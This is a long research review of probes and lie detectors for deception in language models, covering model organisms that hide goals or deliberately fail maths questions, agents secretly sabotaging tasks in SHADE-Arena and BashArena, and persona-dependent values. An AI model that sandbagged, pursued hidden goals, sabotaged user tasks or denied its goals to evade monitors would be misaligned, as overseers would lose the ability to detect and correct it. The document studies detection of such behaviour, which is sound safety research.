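Perhaps no training set can teach a probe to detect deception in general because deception isn't a single thing. People use the word for false statements, misleading true ones, concealed abilities and broken promises. These are united by their effect on someone else's beliefs, and a model may have no internal feature that corresponds to all of them and nothing else.

Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some of the three open models tested could reliably deceive by saying misleading things that weren't false. Suppose a seller asked about a car's accidents replies that it passed inspection last week. If that is true, a perfect truth probe would not flag the reply. An intention to mislead might still be detectable in the activations, but a probe for it would need different training data.

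Natarajan and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that deception is several different things. In nine of the ten test datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest, but no single probe trained on instruction pairs did well on all ten. Separate directions for each kind of deception would explain this pattern, but a single direction would explain it equally well if each dataset had its own shortcuts, since a probe trained on a dataset can use them.

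Their other results are mixed on how much different kinds of deception have in common. When they compared how 16 targeted probes scored the same replies, scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other kinds had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. The counterfeiting probe's scores did not match any other probe's closely enough for the two to be grouped. Several of the test sets they generated were also easy for many of the probes, and they acknowledge that the targeted probes may partly detect a shared intention to deceive. A few principal components also worked on three unfamiliar datasets, which suggests that some kinds of deception have more in common than ordinary probes reveal.

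Leaving one kind of deception out of training is a better test of whether deception is a single concept than training one probe on every known kind. In thousands of dimensions, a probe's weighted sum can add up a separate signal for each kind it was trained on. Sandbagging is the kind that detectors have most often missed. Gemma's generic probe stayed near chance on it, selecting components improved its detection least, and Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned models failed to detect it unless they had trained on another false claim of inability. A builder who suspects that deception is several concepts can train a probe for each one, as Natarajan and colleagues recommend, but has to know in advance which kinds the model might use.

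## Tests on models trained to hide a belief or goal

Most of the lies described so far followed from something in the prompt, such as an instruction, a role or a threat. The lies that worry safety researchers most would come from a capable model that acquired a goal during training and hid it, but nobody has a labelled collection of those. Researchers therefore build substitutes called model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known hidden behaviour. The prompt doesn't mention this behaviour, so a detector can't succeed by picking up an instruction to lie.

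But a lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes is false, and training a model to say something false doesn't guarantee that the model believes it is false. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to say that the sky is green. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, point out that the model may still believe the sky is blue, in which case it is lying, but it may also have come to believe the sky is green, or have learned to answer "green" as a reflex. The answer is the same in all three cases, but a lie detector should flag it only in the first.

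### Objections to the labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they would need to test a detector of strategic deception. They treat a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming it has that belief helps predict what it does. If you know what a dog wants, you can often tell what it believes from where it goes. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, so many combinations explain the same behaviour. A model that only chats takes no actions apart from talking, so when two of its statements conflict, there may be no other action to show which one it believes.

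Some deceptive behaviour is a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog. One way to test this is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts, for instance whether the dog stops whining when its owner is clearly sceptical.

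Role-play also makes the labels uncertain. One scenario in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it to guess who would write such prompts, it very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. It rarely did so for prompts from real users. MASK labels the agent's answer dishonest, but a detector that doesn't flag it may be right.

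A prompt can also change what a model believes. The words "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always ended the roles Gemini was given from MASK. But after a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that Gemini may sincerely have believed it was Qwen.

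Smith and colleagues had hoped that fine-tuning would get around these problems, but came to doubt it. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so it may only produce more reflexes. Synthetic document fine-tuning is meant to change beliefs instead. Researchers generate many documents from a fictional world where a claim is true, then train the model on them. This sometimes implants the belief and sometimes doesn't, especially when the claim is implausible, and checking whether it worked is no easier than checking any other belief. If the researchers also train the model never to reveal the belief, they lose the most direct way to check. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender.

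Even with perfect labels, a probe could generalize from one lie to another only if the two shared something inside the model. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is just a huge table of stored replies. An observer might classify some replies as lies, but nothing in the table would distinguish them from the rest. The researchers expect simple reflexes in real models to have separate mechanisms too. A probe that fails on a model organism that lies by reflex might therefore still detect a strategic liar, and success on the organism would be equally weak evidence that the probe can detect one.

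### Verifying a hidden belief

Proving that a model organism holds a belief it denies requires detecting its lie. Builders can therefore use only organisms whose lies some method can already detect, which excludes the hardest cases from the test. Cooney and colleagues accept this circularity and try to limit its effect. Their organisms reveal the belief in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but not in the answer itself.

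An initial survey of seven families of existing model organisms found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For several families, the builders had checked only that the model behaved as intended. Many were based on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself turned out to be unreliable. Before any such training, it falsely confessed in response to 17.5% to 20% of questions about four hidden behaviours. Two newer Qwen models did so for at most 2.5%.

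Cooney and colleagues built each of their own organisms by first writing a system prompt that described a hidden behaviour and instructed the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its answers. They collected the model's replies to about 2,000 questions, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and then fine-tuned the model on the corrected replies without the prompt. They covered seven behaviours, including fabricating citations about AI safety, deliberately failing maths questions asked in English, and assuming that the user is a woman. They trained each behaviour into two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters and dropped one organism that didn't lie consistently, which left 13.

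Cooney and colleagues kept only lies for which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. But the organisms had been trained on such reasoning, so the words "I know the user is female" could be a learned phrase. The researchers therefore added tasks that involved the belief without asking about it. For example, an organism had to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the word for "pleased" depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on the intended belief in 78% of such cases when based on the newer Qwen model and in 60% when based on the older one. A male-user organism from *Liars' Bench* did so in 49%. On 94% of unfamiliar questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

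This is better evidence than the organisms' reasoning alone, but it does not answer one of Smith and colleagues' objections. If every labelled lie comes with written reasoning about lying, a detector of that reasoning scores as well as a detector of lies. More capable models may deceive without writing out any reasoning.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained on 164,470 fictional documents about a family of models that output a special marker whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The researchers then trained the model to stop mentioning evaluation. The marker can reveal the belief when the model's written reasoning doesn't, if it still tracks the belief after the second round of training.

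*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes another approach, which could greatly reduce the training needed to implant beliefs. A single fine-tuning run on many facts is meant to make a model accept any false fact placed in its prompt. On some evaluations, this worked nearly as well as training on documents for each fact separately, but on others it fell short. The rate of belief was still rising as the researchers added training facts.

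### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

For comparison with the organisms, Cooney and colleagues built a test of prompted lies called Varied Deception. It has about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, given under 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying for reasons such as pressure or role-play. They tried four detectors on both kinds of lie:

- **The Apollo probe** is Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe trained on paired instructions.
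- **The did-you-lie probe** takes its activation from the point where the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question about whether it lied. Its training examples include models that lied and confessed as well as models that lied and denied it.
- **The unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other matters and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards "yes".
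- **The reasoning judge** is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the chain of thought, but not the system prompt, and grades its confidence that the model lied.

On prompted lies from 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability was between 0.41 and 0.71. For the judge, part of this trend probably comes from the models' written reasoning. The judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on four older models that write no chain of thought, and at least 0.74 on all the others. Written reasoning doesn't explain the probes' improvement as easily, which suggests that more capable models represent prompted lying more accessibly.

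Lies instilled by training were much harder to detect.

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | Median AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The did-you-lie probe had scored 0.88 and 0.93 on prompted lies in the two Qwen models used to build the organisms, so its score fell more than the medians suggest. The reasoning judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

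A misplaced threshold again caused part of the probes' failure. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary replies from the Alpaca dataset. Both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies. If the scores of lies and honest answers formed two bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The did-you-lie probe came close to this, but the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was barely above chance. A better threshold could have closed much of the gap between them, but it could not have reversed the drop from prompted to trained lies.

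In a control experiment that helps separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the behaviour, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompts for the gender organisms, without any fine-tuning. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was still at chance (0.50), with an AUROC of 0.68, so fine-tuning can't be the main reason it failed to generalize to this kind of lie. The did-you-lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so Cooney and colleagues attributed its lower scores on the trained organisms to fine-tuning.

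That conclusion is based on one behaviour and one base model. In the prompted version, the context included an instruction to deny knowing the user's gender, which applied to the lies but not to the control questions about other topics. Fine-tuning moved the behaviour into the weights but also removed that instruction. The did-you-lie probe may have depended on traces of the instruction, much as Kumar's probes apparently did.

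This kind of probe has also failed on other trained models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, competed in Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 contest whose test models included versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. The organizers' baseline did-you-lie probe had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.71 on two of the six combinations of dataset and model family. It was near chance on three and inverted on the last, at 0.34. EleutherAI's best method without access to activations had a small, separate model check the facts in each reply, and it averaged 0.926. Adding a probe and the tested model's own assessment of its reply raised this only to 0.945. But fact-checking worked because the contest's lies mostly contained claims that an outsider could check, which a denial of a hidden goal does not.

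### What lie detectors could be for

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among many in an audit. It only has to raise the chance of finding something wrong, and it would still help if it detected general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically. The strong hope is that a detector will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is a less than 5% chance the model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control.

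Such a claim needs both a high score on model organisms and an argument that the detector will miss no more lies in use than it did in testing. The detector could miss more if developers' training makes lies harder to detect than the organisms' training did, or if a model recognizes the test and lies more detectably there than elsewhere. Nobody trained Cooney and colleagues' organisms to evade the detectors. The organisms also learned from replies written under a system prompt, so their lies may still resemble prompted ones. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope far out of reach for current methods and the weak one plausible.

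### A larger training set

A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results by training larger probes on far more data. Their paper, *Telling FIBS*, comes from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. To avoid disputes about intent, they tried to detect only statements that the model believes to be false, which they divided into two kinds. A contextual falsehood contradicts something established earlier in the conversation, as when an agent misreports the result of a tool it has just used. An introspective falsehood, such as denying a hidden goal, can't be recognised from the conversation because whether it counts as one depends on facts about the model.

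Labels for contextual falsehoods don't depend on which model reads the conversation, so a single dataset can train probes for many models. FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) is one such dataset, with 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. About three-quarters of them take an existing conversation with a truthful or deceptive answer and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". The final reply is false if it is "Yes" after a deceptive answer or "No" after a truthful one.

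As in the two-bit example, a probe can fit these transcripts only by using something that combines the earlier answer with the final word. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages. When a family included replies that a model had written itself, they added replies from other sources so that a probe couldn't infer the label from authorship. A check by Claude Fable 5 put the share of wrong labels at 0.74%. FIBS's main weaknesses are that most of its situations are artificial and that the models under test wrote almost none of it.

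They trained four kinds of probe, all on the same six layers. The parameter counts are for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation.

| Probe | What it does | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Averages six linear probes, one per layer, at the last token | 25,000 |
| MLPEnsemble | Does the same with six small neural networks | 6.3 million |
| EFC | Joins and compresses the layers at each token, then uses the averages across tokens and how the compressed values vary together | 3.2 million |
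| Axial | Uses a small transformer to combine information across tokens and then across layers | 7.3 million |

In most tests, the researchers added a question to the transcript and filled in the model's reply themselves, once with "Yes" and once with "No". They used the difference between the probe's two scores as the final score, which cancels out anything that raises both scores equally, such as an unusual topic.

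### Catching agents that sabotage a task

SHADE-Arena and BashArena test whether a monitor can catch an AI agent that pursues a secret task alongside the one its user asked for. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to repay friends after a holiday, while the system prompt tells it to send $5,000 to someone else without the user noticing. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored the answer "No".

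The best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors that read the agent's actions as text. The difference was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model, the EFC probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a much larger model.

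These results show that probes can work on long tasks very unlike their training data, but the comparison favoured the probes in several ways. The text monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning. Commercial providers blocked many requests to the monitors based on their models, so those monitors weren't tested fairly. The thresholds came from the test data, so it's unclear how well thresholds chosen in advance would work.

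The agents' prompts also instructed them to sabotage the task, so a probe might detect that instruction rather than the sabotage itself. The design partly guards against this by counting the steps before the sabotage as honest, even though the agent has already read the instruction. In one example, the axial probe's score crossed its threshold at the step where the agent began its secret task. An agent that chose to sabotage a task without being told to could still have different activations.

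Probe design made little difference on most of the larger models, where the four probes scored within 0.05 of one another on SHADE-Arena. The exception was Kimi K3, on which the axial and EFC probes both scored 0.98, the MLPEnsemble 0.94 and the LinearEnsemble 0.89.

Scores on SHADE-Arena kept rising as Hollinsworth and colleagues increased the training set from 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, with no sign of levelling off. Even the smallest training sets included all 28 families, so the gain came from more examples of the same kinds of falsehood.

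This seems to conflict with Hopkins and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit came within 400 examples and that combining more datasets didn't help on new types of lie. However, the detectors faced different tasks in the two tests. The sabotage question, like most of FIBS, is a follow-up whose true answer depends on what has already happened in the conversation. Hopkins and colleagues' detectors had to generalize between lies as different as feigned incompetence and false explanations of an answer. More data may help a probe learn a general way to check a reply against its context, without helping it when the context doesn't show whether the reply is a lie.

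In November 2026, FAR.AI introduced another dataset, *SynthDeception*, which consists entirely of synthetic but realistic scenarios with AI agents in many domains. It addresses a gap in FIBS, which contains few situations that resemble real agent work. FAR.AI uses it to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes on models of different sizes.

### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on introspective falsehoods. In one test, they kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a note claiming that the answer key marked a particular option. Some models switched to that option without mentioning the note in their answers. The researchers then asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the answer key. If the model had switched, "Yes" was a lie. On Qwen models with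 at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe ranked lies above honest answers almost perfectly.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes at a threshold carried over from the training data, which is rare. They set it to flag 5% of honest FIBS transcripts. On all but the weakest models, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies and flagged at most 7% of the honest answers. With the reasoning removed, the LinearEnsemble and MLPEnsemble probes never caught more than 42% of the lies. On the two weakest models, the axial and EFC probes flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers. The larger probe designs therefore mattered more at a fixed threshold than the AUROCs on most models would suggest.

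Another test used Chinese models' answers to politically sensitive questions. Researchers had not trained these falsehoods into the models. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. However, the test counted only clearly deceptive and clearly truthful answers, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The truthful answers came from between 2 and 22 of the 90 questions, so differences in topic may have helped the probes.

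The hidden-goal test used Cooney and colleagues' seven organisms on the newer Qwen model, plus a new one called Bird Labs. Each organism denied having its own goal, which was a lie, and denied having other organisms' goals, which was true. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning from the transcript and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They compared the axial probe with a self-report score, which needs no probe. The score measures how likely the organism is to answer "No" rather than "Yes" to that question.

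| Organism's hidden behaviour | Axial probe, AUROC | Self-report, AUROC | Lies the probe caught at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Overpraises Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Fabricates citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
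| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms, so its training on contextual falsehoods carried over to most of these hidden goals. But its median was 90.8%, slightly below the 91.3% for self-report, which involves asking the model and looking at the probabilities of its answers. Probe design hardly mattered, with medians from 89% to 91% for the four kinds of probe.

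Self-report apparently succeeded because these organisms had learned to deny particular goals, but not to give a convincing answer when asked whether the denial was truthful. Smith and colleagues had warned that models trained to lie often do little to hide that they lied, which makes simple questioning unrealistically effective. A model trained to hide its goal more thoroughly might defeat self-report. For monitoring, the more important question is whether a probe would still work on such a model.

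The last column gives a rough test of the strong hope. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to have a certain hidden goal or not. The model denies the goal, and a probe catches 40% of false denials, the median here, while flagging 2% of honest ones. If the probe flags the denial, the probability of a hidden goal rises to 95%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 38%, since 0.60/(0.60 + 0.98) = 0.38. To bring it below 5%, the probe would have to catch about 95% of false denials. Only Bird Labs came near that level. Asking more questions would help if the probe's misses were independent, but a probe that misses one false denial may well miss the next for the same reason.

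### Whether a missed lie was a lie

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe may have been right about the organism that fails maths questions. This organism had learned to reason "I am trained to underperform", where others reason "I know the user is male", and perhaps it didn't believe in its goal when they asked. They tested this by placing an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, so that the organism first answered a maths question badly and then denied that it underperforms. The probe's AUROC for this organism rose from 0.63 to 0.93, and it also rose for every other organism.

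The example may have made the belief active, but it also put a wrong answer in the transcript. That made the denial close to a contextual falsehood, which the probe had learned to detect. Either effect could explain the higher score.

Results from a different detector cast some doubt on the idea that there was no belief to find. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given the activations from the original denials, the oracle reached an AUROC of 0.80 on this organism, and self-report reached 0.72, so there was a signal that the probe missed. The oracle read every layer and the whole conversation, while the probe read only six layers of the final exchange. But this organism was also the hardest of the eight for the oracle, which caught only 6% of its lies at a 2% false-positive rate.

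The dispute raises the problem of circularity in belief verification again. If researchers conclude that a model held no contrary belief whenever a probe fails to flag its denial, no result can count against the probe. They need evidence about the belief that doesn't depend on the probe. The evidence for the maths organism conflicts, because the model states the goal in its reasoning and usually acts on it, but the detectors find only weak signs of a lie when it denies the goal out of context.

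Hollinsworth and colleagues designed the Bird Labs organism to test the effect of context. A line in the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise or free customer. With enterprise customers, the organism recommends renting computing power from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denies having this goal. With free customers, it behaves like the original model. On held-out questions about graphics processors, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 replies to enterprise customers and in none of 159 replies to free customers. It denied the goal to both groups.

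The probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of those to free customers at the same threshold. The same weights produced both sets of denials after nearly the same text. Hollinsworth and colleagues interpret this as two personas, or characters that the model can adopt, only one of which has the goal. The separation isn't complete, because the AUROC for the denials to free customers was still 0.75. Even so, an auditor who questioned the model as a free customer would probably learn nothing about how it treats enterprise customers. Even a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag the denial, because it would be true of the persona that gave it.

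### Two studies of the same organisms

Cooney and colleagues reported a median balanced accuracy of 0.65 for the did-you-lie probe, while Hollinsworth and colleagues reported AUROCs mostly above 0.90 on seven of the same kinds of organism. Much of this difference arises because balanced accuracy depends on a fixed threshold, while AUROC measures ranking. The did-you-lie probe's median AUROC was 0.75. Hollinsworth and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing the axial probe against honest answers to control questions, with the organisms' reasoning left in place and no follow-up question.

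| Organisms | Did-you-lie probe | Axial probe | Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (two) | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Maths (one) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| The other four | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72 to 0.80 |
| Median across organisms | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

The last column gives the range over four layers. Because the linear probes used the same training data as the axial one, we can partly separate the effect of probe design from that of training data. The axial design accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 gap between the two studies' medians at the best layer, and for all of it at the worst. The rest, at most about 0.11, must come from the other differences between the studies.

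The training data is an obvious possible explanation for the different results. The did-you-lie probe learned from each organism's own answers about which country a city is in, followed by a confession or a denial. FIBS covered far more situations, but the organisms had written none of it. The studies also used different honest examples. Cooney and colleagues used questions about behaviours such as knowing the user's age, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used denials of the other organisms' goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results also cover only the newer Qwen model, while Cooney and colleagues averaged over both models. The gender organisms had shown stronger signs of the intended belief on the newer model.

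Both studies kept only lies for which the chain of thought showed the hidden goal, so the choice of lies can't explain the gap. This selection limits what can be concluded from either result about a model that conceals a goal without writing about it. In the closer comparison, the axial probe also read activations from a transcript in which the organism had just written down the goal and its plan to deny it. Without that reasoning, and with the follow-up question, the probe's median over the same seven organisms was 0.90.

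The two studies' results differ less at a strict threshold than in their headline figures. The axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies at a false-positive rate of about 2%, or a balanced accuracy of roughly 0.69, compared with 0.65 for the did-you-lie probe. The axial probe also had the advantage of a threshold set on each organism's own honest answers, while the did-you-lie probe's threshold was set on ordinary Alpaca replies.

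## Probes for values and the effect of persona

The Bird Labs organism promoted its company to one group of customers but not to the other, with the same weights in both cases. This dependence on circumstances is one reason values are harder to probe than false statements. A false statement occupies particular tokens, so the builder of a probe knows where to read, and people agree on the label for settled facts. A value is a disposition that appears across many situations. A model might put users' safety ahead of its developer's sales, but its activations need not reflect this while it explains how to cook pasta. Values are also harder to label. A model that advises a customer against an expensive product may care about the customer, or it may have learned that frank advice gets good ratings, and we can't tell which from one reply.

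Researchers therefore probe for narrower things, which are easy to confuse. When a user asks whether to report a colleague's fraud, the activations may represent that the question involves loyalty, as they would for a novel about a gang. They may also represent a judgement that reporting is the better option. Something in them also causes the model to recommend one option over the other. A probe could detect the topic or the judgement perfectly and still miss what causes the recommendation.

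### Labels from the model's own choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offered a way to get labels without asking people what a model values. The researcher gives the model two options at a time, records which one it picks, and fits a number to each option, called its utility, that best accounts for the choices. In a Thurstonian model, a standard choice for this step, an option's appeal varies randomly around an average μ with a spread of σ, and

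P(the model picks A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If A has an average of 1, B has an average of 0 and both spreads are 1, the model picks A 76% of the time. Doubling every number leaves the choices unchanged, so the utilities of two models can be correlated but not compared as amounts.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used this method on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The models chose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included ordinary user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. A linear probe then learned to predict a task's utility from the activation at the end of the prompt. On new tasks, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured utilities on Gemma and 0.94 on Qwen. On topics left out of training entirely,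 the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model did worse, especially on left-out topics, so task content doesn't fully explain the result.

The probe transfers well, but the left-out topics came from the same five datasets as the rest. Fomin's harm probes lost much of their accuracy only when a whole dataset was left out. Gilg and colleagues refit their probe without each dataset in turn, and its direction kept a cosine of at least 0.705 with the original. This measures the direction's stability but doesn't show how well the probe predicts choices in the left-out dataset.

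The preference probe also separated true statements from false ones without being trained to. The gap between their average scores was 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen, which would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82 if the scores were normally distributed with equal variance. Gilg and colleagues count this as generalization, since a helpful assistant presumably prefers to say true things. However, it complicates using the probe as a monitor, because a low score could reflect a low preference for a task or only a false sentence.

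### Preferences under another persona

Gilg and colleagues then gave Gemma six personas, including a mathematician bored by fiction, a slacker, and a villain who enjoys cruelty. They measured each persona's utilities separately and applied the probe trained on the default assistant. If the probe detected only the assistant's preferences, it should predict a persona's choices no better than the assistant's own utilities do. The villain's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's utilities but +0.24 with the probe's predictions. The probe beat this baseline for every other persona too, so part of what it detects changes with the persona.

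A correlation of 0.24 still accounts for only 6% of the variation in the villain's preferences. Training on more personas helped, as varied writing styles had helped Kumar's deception probes. With the number of tasks held at 2,000, the average correlation on personas left out of training rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four.

Gilg and colleagues also paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject and read the probe after a reply that carried out each request. On Gemma, the harmless version scored 4.52 points higher under the default assistant persona, but the harmful version scored 1.15 points higher under the villain persona. The text-embedding probe still scored the harmless version higher under the villain. On Qwen, and at the end of the user's message on either model, the gap shrank but didn't reverse.

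Transfer almost disappeared when the persona came from training. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, which largely reversed its preferences. The assistant probe's predictions correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and those of a probe trained on the sadist correlated at +0.05 with the assistant's. On their own data, the assistant probe had reached 0.94 and the sadist probe 0.71. Results were more encouraging on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where a probe trained on the original model beat the baseline on all eleven fine-tuned characters. But Gilg and colleagues picked the best layer for each character, which requires knowing that character's preferences.

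The evidence on values acquired in training consists of one clear failure and one partial success, on different models. The failure is the more worrying result because safety researchers fear a model that acquires its goals in training rather than from a prompt. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* points to a similar problem with traits such as assertiveness, which the models it tested encoded differently when prompted with different personas.

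### Moral values

Moral psychologists sort moral concerns into broad foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these correspond to distinct linear directions, which form while a model learns to predict text and change selectively in later training. Intervening on these directions altered the models' moral behaviour in predictable ways. This does not make the loyalty direction a measure of how much a model values loyalty, which depends on what the model does when loyalty conflicts with something else.

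*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes for ethical frameworks transfer between a Llama and a Qwen model. Compared with probes trained on the model they were tested on, the transferred probes did 32.5% worse in one direction and 47.6% worse in the other. The drop is hard to interpret, because there is no reason to expect models from different families to share a coordinate system, even if they represent the same concepts. The best layers for probing were also far apart, at 63 and 17.

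Monitoring requires a different test, in which a probe is trained on one kind of moral conflict and then used to predict the same model's choices in another. There is little evidence of this kind. The closest comes from Gilg and colleagues' study of task preferences, but a preference for mathematics over marketing copy is very different from a willingness to resist being shut down.

### A scholar of 1500

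Personas affect truth probes as well. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 41% to 89% of that era's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes also shifted towards "true" on these statements. A lie detector based on such a probe would therefore tend to classify the scholar's false answers as truthful. This fits Hopkins and colleagues' suggestion that a model may represent a role's account of the world as true while it plays the role.

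*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that role-play changed the readings of truth probes very little. The study gave models 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin. It compared false statements the persona would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, with false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. Probe readings were scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

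They also tested behaviour by presenting a false claim as something the model had said, then either challenging it ("Are you sure?") or asking a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

| Training | Rise in probe reading | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
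| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training teaches the model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. Emergent misalignment is broadly malicious behaviour that can result from training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The emergent misalignment row isn't strictly comparable with the others because its probe reading comes from claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while its behavioural rates cover 13 categories of claim, including harmless controls. Even so, a probe reading is evidently a poor guide to how firmly a model will defend a claim. Character training made the model defend false beliefs more than four times as often as ordinary fine-tuning did, but raised the probe reading by only 0.07 more.

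The disagreement with Ghosh may be smaller than it looks, because Sturgeon and colleagues also found that persona prompts affected the probe selectively. For all 15 personas, the prompts lowered the readings of falsehoods in general but had a smaller effect on those the persona would have believed. Sturgeon and colleagues concluded that role-play is shallow by comparing how far the readings moved with the distance between false and true.

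The era's false beliefs also scored oddly high in a model with no persona. After ordinary fine-tuning they scored 0.43, a rise of only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, more than a third of the way to "true". Perhaps the probe responds partly to how often people have asserted a claim, which is the kind of confusion Levinstein and Herrmann had warned about.

### Readable information and causes of behaviour

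If a persona changes a model's answers by changing what the model represents as true, then blocking the truth signal should undo most of the change. Ghosh tested this by knocking out the truth directions. The usual way to do so is to subtract from each activation y its component along the direction, written here as a vector u of length 1:

y′ = y − (y · u)u

If y is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), removing the component of y along u gives (0, 4). Later layers then receive the same value along u whether the statement is true or false.

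Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If a model affirmed 5% of the false beliefs without the persona and 60% with it, a 13% reduction in that 55-point effect would lower the 60% to about 53%. Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model gives its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. The results were similar when models wrote full sentences.

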